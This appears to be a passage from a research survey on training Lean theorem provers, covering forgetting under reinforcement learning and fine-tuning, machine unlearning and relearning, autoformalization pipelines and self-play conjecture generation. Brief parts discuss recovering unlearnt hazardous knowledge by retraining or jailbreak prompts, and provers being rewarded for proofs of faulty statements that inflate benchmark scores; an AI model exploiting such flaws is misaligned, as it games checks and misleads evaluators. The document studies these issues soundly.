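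The same caution applies to a result from outside formal proof. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports that a small Llama model's MMLU score fell from 46.1% to 25.4%, where guessing gives 25%, after another group trained it to do school mathematics with its reasoning compressed into internal vectors. The paper concludes that the general knowledge is "gone, not merely degraded". But the model still scored 50.8% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how an everyday scene continues, where guessing also gives 25%. The model clearly knew something about everyday life, and a score at chance on MMLU doesn't show whether facts were erased or suppressed.

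### Why reinforcement learning changes a model less

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers it is given. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared how much each method makes a model forget.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using the same prompts for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers. Because gentler training causes less forgetting but also less learning, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs from each method. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task, including MMLU and HellaSwag. Scores on these benchmarks hardly changed as reinforcement learning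 improved the new skill, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning. The drop was steepest when the model was trained on mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the *new* task had moved from the base model's. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a prompt *x* it is

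KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(*y* | *x*) log [π₀(*y* | *x*) / π(*y* | *x*)],

where the sum runs over possible answers *y*, π₀ gives the base model's probabilities and π those of the fine-tuned model. It is zero when the two agree. Averaged over the new task's prompts, it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and for 96% in a small image-recognition network that they could study more thoroughly. In that network, the size of the change in the weights was a much weaker predictor, at 34 to 58% depending on the measure.

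Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a base model attempts a theorem by induction 60% of the time, by citing a library lemma 20% of the time, and fails otherwise. Reinforcement learning that rewards either proof can drop the failures and scale up the rest, giving 75% induction and 25% lemma. Now suppose developers fine-tune the same model on a collection in which every proof cites the lemma. It ends at 100% lemma. Both models now always succeed, but the first has a divergence from the base model of 0.22 and the second 1.61. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that simple rescaling of this kind gives the closest distribution to the original among all those that contain only correct answers. (The proof, like the example, takes the divergence in the opposite direction, which predicted forgetting almost as well.)

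One of their variants is nearly the same as expert iteration. It trains only on the model's own correct answers, and it preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. A method that learnt from another model's wrong answers did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. The benefit seems to come from training on the model's own output. Whether the training is supervised matters less, because supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning also gave the better trade-off.

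So practising on its own proofs gives a prover some protection against forgetting, including forgetting the world knowledge in its weights. Goedel-Prover-V2 fits this pattern, since its function-calling score collapsed during supervised fine-tuning and was higher after reinforcement learning, at 18.1%. AlphaProof is a less clear case. It trained for a million steps, and many small changes can add up to a large one. It also learned from stored past results, many of which came from a search that can find proof steps the network rated unlikely. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study methods that learn from older data in this way. They also have no explanation for why a larger divergence disrupts old knowledge, and do not know whether the rule holds for the largest models.

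Reinforcement learning can also narrow what a prover does. *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewarding provers only for proofs the checker accepts teaches them to break problems into trivial pieces and hand them to automatic tactics. In one proof reproduced in the paper, a Kimina prover guesses the value of an unknown and leaves the tactics to confirm it. The paper describes the underlying ability both as "latent" and as degraded. Bad habits in finished proofs are compatible with either description, and they aren't direct evidence about the prover's factual knowledge.

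### Knowledge that comes back

Research on machine unlearning, which aims to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model, has tested more directly whether lost facts return. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion (2025)* describes a 6-billion-weight model whose score on the chosen material fell from 78.90 to 0.00 after unlearning. Rephrased questions, worked examples, a jailbreak prompt and compression of the weights all left the score at or below 0.03. Retraining raised it to 78.21, so the low scores on those tests did not show that the knowledge was gone.

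Retraining can restore unlearnt knowledge even when the new text is about something else. According to *BLUR* (2025), models that had unlearnt the content of certain biomedical articles regained some of it after fine-tuning on harmless general-purpose data. Usually only part of the knowledge returns. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) modestly retrained versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama model that had unlearnt hazardous biology and computer security. Accuracy rose by 27 percentage points for one unlearning method and by 30 for another. Some other versions recovered little, but only because unlearning had severely damaged their general behaviour. A prover that answers no questions before or after retraining might be damaged in the same way, so its failure to answer would not show that it lacks the knowledge.

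One explanation is that training after pretraining adds shallow controls over the model's knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tests the idea that this training creates shallow circuits that block particular responses in particular contexts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that the usual unlearning methods mostly change the directions in which the model's internal activations vary most. Retraining easily reverses those changes, but changes to the minor directions, which the usual methods barely touch, are harder to reverse.

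However, retraining does not always recover forgotten knowledge. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained a model on two of five forgotten topics and tested it on the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 questions after 200 training steps and only 9 of 60 after 1,000. This looks much more like erasure, though longer or better-chosen retraining might recover more.

Lean proofs aren't designed to remove facts from a model, so we might expect facts that survive deliberate unlearning to survive proof training too. But proof training can last far longer than an unlearning run and can overwrite a good deal by accident. The studies suggest that suppression is a serious possibility for any prover that starts from a base model, but they don't show how many of its facts are suppressed, erased or still usable.

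### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

The alternative is to remove unwanted text before pretraining, so that the weights contain no facts that brief retraining could recover. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) claims in its subtitle that filtering pretraining data builds "tamper-resistant safeguards" into open-weight models. Someone who wants such a model to have the missing knowledge must find the facts and train the model on them, because a hundred examples about something else would not be enough.

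However, a filter must detect a fact in every form it might take, and the same fact can appear in a research paper, a lecture or an exam. *Deep Ignorance* includes prompts for rewriting dense scientific documents as lectures and multiple-choice exams. A model can also gain the missing facts later, since anyone with access to the weights can train it further and a user can put the facts into a prompt.

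A prover that knows nothing about people would also need a much broader filter than a model that lacks one dangerous specialism, because people appear in nearly everything people write. Selecting whole pages for their mathematics, as Shao and colleagues did, would not be enough, and a stricter filter would remove some of the mathematics and code that make pretraining useful. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so a developer who starts from a downloaded Qwen model cannot use it. Nor does it change the formal data used in later training, much of which consists of problems that people wrote and a language model translated into Lean.

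## What crosses over when a language model translates human problems into Lean?

Provers train on far more theorem statements than people have written in Lean. Most of the extra statements come from autoformalization, in which a language model translates ordinary mathematics into a formal language. DeepSeek-Prover, Goedel-Prover and AlphaProof relied on it for most of their training problems. The original problems come from exams, competitions and internet forums, and some are about shops and classrooms. How much of this everyday detail reaches the prover depends on what the translation keeps.

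### A word problem in Lean

Here is a made-up problem, as an illustration: "A baker sells rolls for $3 and cakes for $20. On Saturday she sold 40 items and took $290. How many cakes did she sell?" One possible translation, with a proof, is this:

```lean
/-- A baker sells rolls for $3 and cakes for $20. On Saturday she sold
40 items and took $290. How many cakes did she sell? -/
theorem baker_saturday (rolls cakes : Nat)
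    (h_items : rolls + cakes = 40)
    (h_takings : 3 * rolls + 20 * cakes = 290) :
    cakes = 10 := by
  omega
```

The first two lines are a comment and do not affect the proof. The names beginning with `h_` label the hypotheses. A theorem must be a statement, so the translator has to turn the question into one by supplying the answer, 10. The tactic `omega` handles simple whole-number arithmetic. A translator would normally leave the proof to the prover and write `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

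Another translation of the same problem is much barer:

```lean
example (a b : Nat) (h₁ : a + b = 40)
    (h₂ : 3 * a + 20 * b = 290) : b = 10 := by
  omega
```

The word `example` introduces an unnamed theorem. The kernel accepts both versions, but training a prover on the full text of the first version exposes it to text about a baker.

| Part of the problem | What happens to it in Lean |
|---|---|
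| The baker, the shop, the buying and selling | Disappears from the mathematics |
| The numbers, the two unknowns, the two equations | Stays, because the theorem needs it |
| Labels for the hypotheses | Stay in some form, but `h₁` does as well as `h_takings` |
| Words such as "rolls", "cakes" and "Saturday" | May stay by accident, as names |
| The English problem | May stay by accident, as a comment |

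The translator needs some world knowledge even if the prover does not. For example, it must restrict a baker's cake sales to whole numbers and treat "took $290" as money coming in. Wu, Huang and colleagues discuss a competition problem in *StepFun-Formalizer* that asks for the lowest price at which Victoria can buy at least 550 doughnuts, which come only in dozens at $7.49 a dozen. Their translator reduced this to the smallest real number *x* such that *x* = 7.49*n* and 12*n* ≥ 550 for some natural number *n*. A rival model mistranslated "dozen" and in effect priced each doughnut at $7.49.

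A version by Claude 4 called a Lean function that does not exist, so Lean would reject it. The version also defined quantities named `target_donuts` and `donuts_per_dozen`, and a corrected one could keep both names.

A theorem's name can also reveal where the problem came from. In one problem from the miniF2F benchmark, Ms. Blackwell gives an exam to a morning class and an afternoon class. The Lean version represents the class sizes as two numbers, `m` and `a`, and omits Ms. Blackwell. The theorem's name, `amc12b_2021_p4`, still identifies an American school competition and the year.

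### The first DeepSeek-Prover, step by step

Xin and colleagues built their training set in 2024 from school and undergraduate exercises, exams and competition problems on the web. They had 869,659 problems after cleaning. They focused on algebra and number theory because problems with explicit conditions and a definite goal are easier to translate than those that need elaborate definitions.

The model that later became the prover also did the translating. It started from DeepSeekMath-Base and translated badly at first, so Xin and colleagues trained it on formal statements from Mathlib paired with GPT-4's English translations of them. They then gave it each problem with its answer and asked for "only the core declaration" in Lean, which discourages comments. The translations printed in the paper also have no theorem names and use labels such as `a`, `D` and `h₀`, so the baker problem would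 probably have been translated into the barer form.

Many translations were too simple to be worth proving, so the model graded each one from "excellent" to "poor". The grading prompt asked whether the statement would interest the Lean community. Its criteria included relevance to current research and possible links with physics or biology, which is a strange standard for school algebra. The prompt also included examples from the validation half of miniF2F. Xin and colleagues discarded everything graded "fair" or "poor". Grading therefore selects statements using the prompt's description of what mathematicians care about, although it adds no facts about the world to the statements themselves.

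A second filter removed statements with contradictory hypotheses, from which anything follows. If a translator miscopied the baker's $290 as $209, no whole numbers of rolls and cakes would fit, and Lean would accept a proof that she sold 10 cakes, or a proof that she sold 11. The developers replaced each statement's conclusion with `False`, asked the model for a proof, and discarded the statement if it found one. One discarded translation assumed that *z*² = −1 for every complex number *z*.

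The two filters together left 712,073 statements, and Xin and colleagues found that at least 20% of these were still incorrect. They do not give a separate count for each filter.

One of the paper's examples shows how a bad statement could get through. It defines *f*(*x*) = *x*³ − *ax* − 1 and claims that if *f*(*x*) ≤ 0 only when *x* is below −1 or above 1, then *a* = 3. No value of *a* meets that condition, because *f*(0) is always −1. But the translator put the condition in the conclusion, as the first half of an "if … then", so replacing the conclusion with `False` removes it. The fault was already in the English problem, which was translated accurately.

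The model then tried to prove each statement and, at the same time, the negation of its conclusion from the same hypotheses, stopping when either search succeeded. If a translator had claimed that the baker sold 10 rolls, the model could quickly prove that she did not. This doesn't settle every false statement. If "sold 40 items" became "sold at least 40 items", the hypotheses would allow 30 rolls and 10 cakes but also 90 rolls and 1 cake. Neither "10 cakes" nor "not 10 cakes" would follow, so both searches would run until they reached their limit.

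Finally, the developers trained the model on all accepted proofs, including proofs of negations, and repeated the process with the improved model. They stopped when the gains became marginal.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems in ordinary language | 869,659 |
| Lean statements after both filters | 712,073 |
| Lean statements with accepted proofs | 8,066,621 |

The last figure is more than eleven times the one above it. Repeated proofs of the same statement, proofs of negations and new translations in later rounds could all have contributed to the increase, but the paper gives no breakdown.

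### The results, and the benchmarks today

The finished prover solved 46.3% of the 244 test problems in miniF2F with 64 attempts at each, and 52.0% cumulatively. GPT-4 solved 23.0% with 64 attempts, and the best earlier system, which searched for a proof step by step, solved 41.0%. On FIMO, a set of 148 harder problems from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the prover solved four with 100 attempts each and a fifth with 4,096, while GPT-4 solved none.

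The translated problems seem to have helped a lot. With 128 attempts per problem, DeepSeekMath-Base solved 27.5% of the miniF2F test. Training on proofs from Mathlib raised this to 31.2%, and training on proofs of translated statements raised it to 42.6%. However, the translated set had 13 times as many tokens as the Mathlib set, and its problems were much more like those in the benchmark, so the comparison does not show that a translated statement helps more than one from Mathlib.

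These results are now out of date. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists a miniF2F score of 243 out of 244 for Seed-Prover, a 2025 system. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports that four recent provers, one with only 4 billion weights, all solve the same 83.2% of the test, and that olympiad problems account for much of the remaining difference between them. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) describes miniF2F as nearly saturated and adds PutnamBench and three recent competitions to its comparison, but does not include FIMO.

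### Getting many statements from one problem

Later developers kept several translations of each problem. *Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) started from about 928,000 problems, including olympiad questions, Chinese school exams, forum posts and everyday word problems from GSM8K. The team trained two translators from a Qwen coding model. One learned from an existing collection of problems paired with Lean statements, and the other from 170,000 translations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Lean had accepted.

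Each translator produced eight versions of every problem. Lean checked whether each version compiled, meaning its syntax and types were in order, and another Qwen model judged four times whether it matched the original. Lin and colleagues discarded versions that did not compile or that the judge approved fewer than two times. For each problem, they then picked one surviving version at random from each translator. About 760,000 problems ended up with two versions, 123,000 with one and 45,000 with none, for a total of 1.64 million statements.

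AlphaProof's translator turned about a million problems into 80 million Lean statements, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a Nature Asia press release about the system.

| System | Human problems | Lean statements | Statements per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover | 869,659 | 712,073 | 0.8 |
| Goedel-Prover | About 928,000 | 1.64 million | 1.8 |
| AlphaProof | About 1 million | About 80 million | About 80 |

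One problem can produce so many statements because a language model's output is partly random and there are many ways to write the same thing in Lean. The baker's takings could be in dollars or cents. Her rolls could be natural numbers, integers or real numbers, and the conclusion could give the number of cakes alone or the number of rolls as well. Some versions will also be wrong, which usually makes them different theorems.

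Problems that ask for an unknown answer allow even more variety, because each guess at the answer produces its own statement. Four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad were of this type. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a thread opened by Wieser (2025), one of AlphaProof's developers, a reader quotes the paper's explanation of how the developers dealt with them. A Gemini model produced hundreds of candidate answers, and it found the correct one for every problem.

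Lin and colleagues think that variety in style is useful in itself. A prover trained on statements from both translators solved 57.6% of miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem, compared with 56.5% and 56.2% for provers trained on one translator's statements. The gain is about three problems in 244, so it could easily be due to chance.

They also print two problems for which their prover could prove one translator's version but not the other's. In both cases the version it failed to prove appears to be false, although they attribute the failure to style. One problem asks for the value of *a* that makes 2^|*x*| + 3*x*² + *ax* + 1 an even function. The unproved translation, as printed, introduces `a` only after the hypothesis that uses it. Under its default settings, Lean then treats the `a` in the conclusion as a new number, so proving the theorem would require proving that an arbitrary number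 is zero.

The other problem is to show that if log₁₀ *x* is a negative real number, then *x* lies between 0 and 1. Lean's library defines logarithms for negative numbers too, by ignoring the minus sign, so *x* = −½ is a counterexample. A person can easily miss mistakes like these, and a judge model can miss them too.

### Why a wrong translation can still be useful

A mistranslation is useless to someone who wants the answer to the original problem. It does less harm in training, because the result is still a mathematical statement and the kernel can still check any proof of it correctly. If the translator writes that the baker's cakes cost $8, the claim that she sold 10 of them becomes false, because at that price she sold 34. Proving it false is about as good an exercise as proving the original.

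The AlphaProof settings that Hubert and colleagues list allow for many false statements. The disprove rate was 50%, so AlphaProof presumably spent half its attempts on refuting statements. In choosing what to attempt next, it gave interesting statements a weight of 1, undecided ones 0.1 and fully proved ones 0.001. Disproved statements had a weight of 0, so a false translation dropped out once AlphaProof had refuted it. Starting with a small search limited the computation spent on statements it could neither prove nor refute. The search began at 250 simulations and grew by 17% after each failure, reaching its cap of 16,000 only after 27 failures.

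The least useful mistranslations make a theorem trivial or its hypotheses contradictory. The prover then receives its reward for a proof that has little to do with the problem, and it may learn to look for such errors. These mistranslations also inflate benchmark scores. Xin and colleagues print two of their five FIMO proofs, and both depend on faults in the benchmark's Lean statements.

The first of these problems is about positive integers *x* and *y* and a triangle with one side of length *x*. The Lean version also allows *x* = 0, and since no triangle has a side of length zero, its hypotheses are contradictory. The second asks for a fraction with a small denominator between √*n* and √(*n* + 1). The Lean version uses a square root that rounds down to a whole number, so the rounded root of *n*, divided by 1, always works. The prover proved both Lean statements but did not solve either olympiad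 problem.

### How accurate translators are now

Lean can check that a translation compiles, but not that it matches the original. Wu and colleagues count a translation as correct only if an automatic search can prove it equivalent to a human expert's version. By this test, their larger model got 40.5% of statements right on one benchmark and 26.7% on another, which they report as the best results at the time. The search can fail on a correct translation, so the true figures are probably higher. When human experts judged a small sample, they accepted half of the model's translations.

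*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested translation into Lean on 227 statements from university textbooks. A translation passed only if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. The pass rate was 10 to 14% for specialised translators and 20 to 27% for general models given one attempt. When GPT-5.2 could search for definitions and read Lean's error messages, 87.2% of its translations compiled, but only 57.7% passed. Error messages help a model write valid Lean, but the model sometimes does so by changing what the theorem means.

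The newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each passed for 83% of the statements with GPT-5.2 as the only judge, compared with 21% for a single attempt by GPT-5.2 itself. A closer review, also by language models, classed only 4 of these two models' 54 rejected translations as real errors, so their accuracy is probably above 83%.

Recent research papers are harder to translate than textbooks. For *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical computer science, experts had to revise 31% of the formal statements that language models helped to draft, but only 15% of the formal proofs. Yuan and colleagues still consider unaided translations highly unreliable, even when judged only on whether they compile. For their own test, they fed Lean's errors back to the translator, had a second model and a human expert compare each translation's meaning with the original's, and then had another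 expert check the result.

### World knowledge and human selection in the data

How much of a translation the prover receives depends on its design. A prover that writes whole proofs, such as Goedel-Prover, may receive the theorem's name and any comments. AlphaProof receives the unfinished proof, where Lean normally shows the variables and hypotheses but not the theorem's name or comments. For the baker problem, it would receive `rolls`, `cakes` and `h_takings`, but not `baker_saturday` or the English text.

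Published proofs don't reliably show whether training data contained comments. Hubert and colleagues print one of AlphaProof's proofs with the English problem above it, but Wieser says humans wrote the comments in the Olympiad proofs that Google DeepMind released in 2024. Goedel-Prover does write its own comments, and in one proof it writes in English that it will first establish that the denominators are positive. The kernel ignores such comments, so expert iteration can carry them into the next round of training along with the proof, but they are about mathematics rather than the world.

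Nobody appears to have counted how often words from a problem's story survive in a large set of translations. The samples that Xin and colleagues and Lin and colleagues print contain hardly any. A set that includes GSM8K probably has more, but mostly isolated nouns and a few numbers such as 12 or 365. What a prover can learn from these words also depends on its earlier training. A network that began as a language model can relate `donuts_per_dozen` to text it was already trained on, while for one that began with random weights the name is only a string of characters that goes with the number 12.

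Human selection affects the data much more. Every problem is there because somebody thought it worth setting, and most have neat answers that a student can reach. Developers then select from these problems, as Xin and colleagues did through their preference for algebra and their grading prompt. These choices affect what the prover can do. When Lin and colleagues added proofs from Mathlib to the training data, their prover's score on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, rose from 13.3% to 15.6%, while its score on miniF2F fell from 56.6% to 54.1%.

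A developer can remove most of the visible world knowledge with a simple program that deletes comments and renames variables, and Lean can confirm that the proofs still work. Such a program cannot remove the influence of people's choice of problems, because that would require replacing the problems. It would also leave the translator's habits in place, such as defining `IsEven` where another model would write out the condition. Any hidden signal from the translator would have to lie in habits like these.

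## What do language models contribute when they invent the theorems?

A translator can only write versions of problems that already exist, and once a prover has solved the ones within its reach, it learns little from more attempts at the others. Developers therefore also use language models to write new statements. A model that does this is called a conjecturer, whether it is a separate system or the prover itself.

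A program that learns Go by self-play needs no conjecturer to supply it with problems. Every game starts from an empty board, the players' moves produce all the later positions, and the rules determine who won. The opponent is a copy of the program, so it improves at the same rate. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) points out that a prover has no opponent, only a set of statements to prove. The difficulty of those statements does not adjust to the prover's strength.

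*Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) gives the example of a prover that trains on 100 theorems from a library and on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The prover would learn to prove the 100 theorems and then stop improving, because no small change to it would bring it closer to proving the conjecture. It needs statements of intermediate difficulty, preferably ones that lead towards a proof of the conjecture.

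Language models contribute judgement about which true statements are worth proving, and they have learned a good deal of it from mathematics written by people. A conjecturer needs this judgement because the axioms don't separate worthwhile statements from trivial ones. For example, a program can derive `(a + b) + 0 = b + a` from `a + b = b + a`, then keep adding zeros forever.

### The Self-play Theorem Prover, step by step

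*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) describes a Self-play Theorem Prover in which one language model both writes conjectures and proves them. Its main experiment started from a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, so the model already had whatever knowledge its weights retained from its predecessors' training on web data.

Dong and Ma used proof libraries such as Mathlib to train the model to make conjectures. They looked for files in which a lemma is followed by two theorems whose proofs both use it. They gave the model the lemma and the earlier theorem with its proof, and trained it to write the later theorem. In effect, the model learned to guess what a human author would state next.

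Self-play then drew on LeanWorkbook, a collection of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. After removing duplicates, Dong and Ma had 89,221 statements without proofs. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model receives a seed, which is a LeanWorkbook statement it has already proved, together with the proof and usually a lemma from that proof. The prompt labels the seed as an easy theorem and asks for a hard one.
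2. The model makes 32 attempts to prove each new conjecture and each LeanWorkbook statement that it has not yet proved. The number of conjectures never exceeds the number of unproved statements, so at least half the effort goes to the original problems.
3. Lean checks the attempts, and the accepted proofs become training data for the proving role.
4. The best conjectures become training data for the conjecturing role.

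One seed states that 1 + *x*² ≤ (1 + *x*)² when *x* is between 0 and 1. The model used it to produce the conjecture that (1 + *x*)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + *x*ⁿ for every whole number *n* ≥ 1. The new statement is harder, but it can be proved the same way, by expanding the power and using the fact that *x* is not negative.

In the fourth step, a conjecture has to meet several conditions before the model trains on it.

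| Condition | What it removes |
|---|---|
| At least one of the attempts succeeds | False statements, and true ones that are too hard for now |
| No more than a quarter of the attempts succeed | Statements that are too easy |
| The accepted proof uses the lemma from the prompt | Statements that have drifted away from the seed |
| The ratio of the shortest proof's length to the statement's length is not in the lowest fifth | Long statements with quick proofs |

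A conjecture meets the first two conditions if the prover proves it in one to eight of 32 attempts. The success rate depends on the current prover, so a conjecture that qualifies in one round may be too easy a few rounds later, and the conjecturer has to keep producing harder ones.

The last condition, which Dong and Ma call an elegancy filter, is meant to catch padding. One conjecture in their appendix concerns positive numbers with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1. Its second half is that the sum of 1/(*a* + *b* + *c*)² and two rearranged copies of it is at least 3/4. Each term equals 1, so this is a complicated way to write 3 ≥ 3/4.

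### How much did self-play help?

Over 48 rounds, the model wrote 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proof attempts. It proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier result from expert iteration. Another team's prover produced that earlier result, so part of the difference may come from the model or the amount of computation. Dong and Ma also ran expert iteration from the same starting model, and self-play proved more statements for the same number of attempts.

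Dong and Ma looked at a sample of 20 unproved LeanWorkbook statements and judged 13 to be unprovable, often because the original problem left out an assumption. They estimate that a perfect prover could prove between 38.7% and 68.5% of the collection, which suggests that the 28.5% proved so far is a larger share of what can be proved than it appears.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two benchmarks with 3,200 attempts per problem. In the third row, self-play used only LeanWorkbook. In the fourth, it also used the validation halves of the two benchmarks.

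| Prover | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.3% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek's own version after reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 22.0% |
| Self-play on LeanWorkbook | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| Self-play with validation problems added | 65.0% | 23.9% |

Newer provers have long overtaken these scores, but the comparison between methods is still useful. A separate experiment in Isabelle shows where the advantage came from. At one point in training, only 131 of the model's 2.5 million attempts on unproved LeanWorkbook statements succeeded, which left almost no new proofs for expert iteration to train on. By contrast, the model proved at least 47% of the conjectures.

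Training on proofs of the conjectures also helped the model on benchmarks other than LeanWorkbook. When Dong and Ma trained a final model without these proofs, its score on miniF2F with 128 attempts fell from 61.2% to 58.3%, and its score on ProofNet fell from 19.5% to 17.4%.

None of this required the conjecturer to state a fact about the world. The conjectures that Dong and Ma print are about inequalities, divisibility and infinite sums. Some have names in the style of the collection, such as `lean_workbook_9229`, which indicate little beyond the source of the seeds. The conjectures also cannot give this prover any world knowledge it lacked, because the same weights produce both the conjectures and the proofs.

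### Why the conjectures converge on a few topics

In early runs, the model wrote mostly conjectures about algebraic manipulation, even when the seed was about number theory. Dong and Ma call this mode collapse and attribute it partly to the large share of inequalities in LeanWorkbook.

When a conjecturer trains on its own successes, a small bias toward one kind of theorem can grow into a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of its conjectures are inequalities and half are number theory, and that 30% of the inequalities pass the filters but only 10% of the number theory does. Inequalities then make up 75% of the conjectures it trains on. If each new round of conjectures has the same proportions as the previous round's training data, inequalities make up 90% of the training data after the second round and 96% after the third. The prover would become very good at inequalities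 but get almost no practice at anything else.

Dong and Ma used several remedies. They allowed no lemma to appear in more than a tenth of the prompts, because a few, such as the fact that a square is never negative, kept recurring. They also changed how much each selected conjecture counts in training. For every unproved statement in the dataset, a program finds the closest conjecture, as measured by the model's internal representations, and increases that conjecture's weight. A conjecture that is not the closest to any statement gets no weight, and weights are capped at about three times the average so that a few conjectures don't dominate.

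These weights pull the conjectures back towards the topics of LeanWorkbook, which reflect what people chose to ask. For the second half of the Lean run, Dong and Ma steered the conjectures further by selecting 128 for each validation problem from miniF2F and ProofNet, and one for each LeanWorkbook statement. They wanted an algorithm that could improve indefinitely without more data. Their system writes its own exercises, but it relies on a fixed set of human problems to keep them varied.

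### AlphaProof's variants of a single problem

AlphaProof uses invented statements more narrowly, to train for a single hard problem. When its ordinary search fails, a language model writes many variants of the problem. For example, a variant of a claim about all whole numbers might cover only even ones or drop a hypothesis. AlphaProof tries to prove the variants, trains on the proofs it finds, and returns to the original with its weights adjusted to this kind of problem. This method is called test-time reinforcement learning because the training happens after the system receives the problem.

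For a short curriculum around one target, Hubert and colleagues start the search on each statement with 125 simulations, half as many as in the main training, and double the number after each failure. A quarter of the training examples come from Mathlib and the main training run, presumably so that AlphaProof does not lose its general skills while it specialises.

Their supplementary results give solve rates by subject on a benchmark of olympiad problems and another of Putnam problems. A TPU-day is one day of running a TPU, a Google chip for neural networks.

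| Subject | Search, 2 TPU-minutes | Search, 12 TPU-hours | With variants, 50 TPU-days | With variants, 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| Olympiad combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| Olympiad number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
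| Putnam geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |

Solve rates are higher with variants in all but one subject. However, 50 TPU-days is 100 times as much computation as 12 TPU-hours, and 500 TPU-days is 1,000 times as much. The table has no row for plain search with 50 TPU-days, so it cannot show how much of the gain comes from the variants rather than the extra computation.

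The linear algebra results hint that the variants matter. Searching 360 times more raised the solve rate by only 0.2 percentage points, while moving to variants with 100 times more computation raised it by 11. But the percentages suggest that the set has only 18 problems, in which case 11 points would be two problems.

Geometry is the exception, with a lower score at 50 TPU-days than at 12 TPU-hours. The 12-hour figure may be a copying error, because it is nine times the two-minute figure and identical to the number theory figure for the same budget.

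What the language model contributes here, and the kernel cannot, is a sense of which other problems would be good practice for this one.

### A general-purpose model as conjecturer

In *LeanConjecturer*, Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025) used o3, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI, to generate conjectures. They gave it 40 files from Mathlib, one at a time, and asked for as many theorems as possible that were "similar but not identical" to those in the file, without proofs or annotations. A simple program then added the imports and variable declarations each statement needed. The new statements went into the prompt for the next round, for up to 15 rounds.

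Of the 12,289 conjectures that o3 wrote, 10,950 were valid Lean. For 4,130 of these, a Lean search command found no existing theorem that would prove the statement at once. Lean's general-purpose tactic `aesop` failed to prove 3,776 of those. Some of the 3,776 may be false, since `aesop`'s failure shows only that a statement is not easy to prove. Onda and colleagues used DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to look for proofs of conjectures, and also trained it on conjectures about the interior and closure of sets, all derived from a single file.

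The arrangement resembles the divided design that commenters debated on the Alignment Forum, except that this prover was also built from a general language model. If a developer instead trained a prover from random weights on o3's conjectures, with the names replaced, the choice of statements would still reflect the Mathlib authors' interests and what o3 produces as a slight variation.

### When can a conjecturer keep a prover improving?

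Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, study the conditions under which this kind of training keeps working. They represent all theorems as points in an infinite graph, where an edge joins two theorems if every prover of the type under study is about as likely to prove one as the other. The conjecturer starts at a theorem the prover knows and moves at random to a neighbour.

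Suppose training gives the prover a probability of at least *p* of proving a typical theorem in its training data. By assumption, its chance of proving a neighbouring theorem differs by at most *p*/2, so that chance is at least *p*/2, and a modest number of attempts will produce a proof. The prover trains on that proof, its chance of proving the new theorem rises to *p*, and the conjecturer can move one step further.

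Whether the prover's knowledge grows quickly then depends on the shape of the graph. Chen and Li require that, for some constant κ, every finite set of theorems *A* satisfies

number of edges leading out of *A* ≥ (total number of edge-ends in *A*) / κ.

In other words, a fixed share of the connections must always lead to new theorems. A chain in which each theorem has two neighbours does not meet this condition, because a stretch of any length has only two edges leading out. The condition holds with κ = 2 if the graph keeps branching, so that every theorem has four neighbours and the branches never rejoin.

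Let ε be the share of the training theorems on which the prover falls short of *p*. Chen and Li prove that after *t* rounds, with high probability, the number of theorems the prover can prove is at least a constant times

[(1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²))]²ᵗ.

The guaranteed number grows exponentially if ε is below 1/(2κ²), which is 12.5% in the branching example. With ε at 5%, it grows by about 18% per round and doubles in a little over four rounds.

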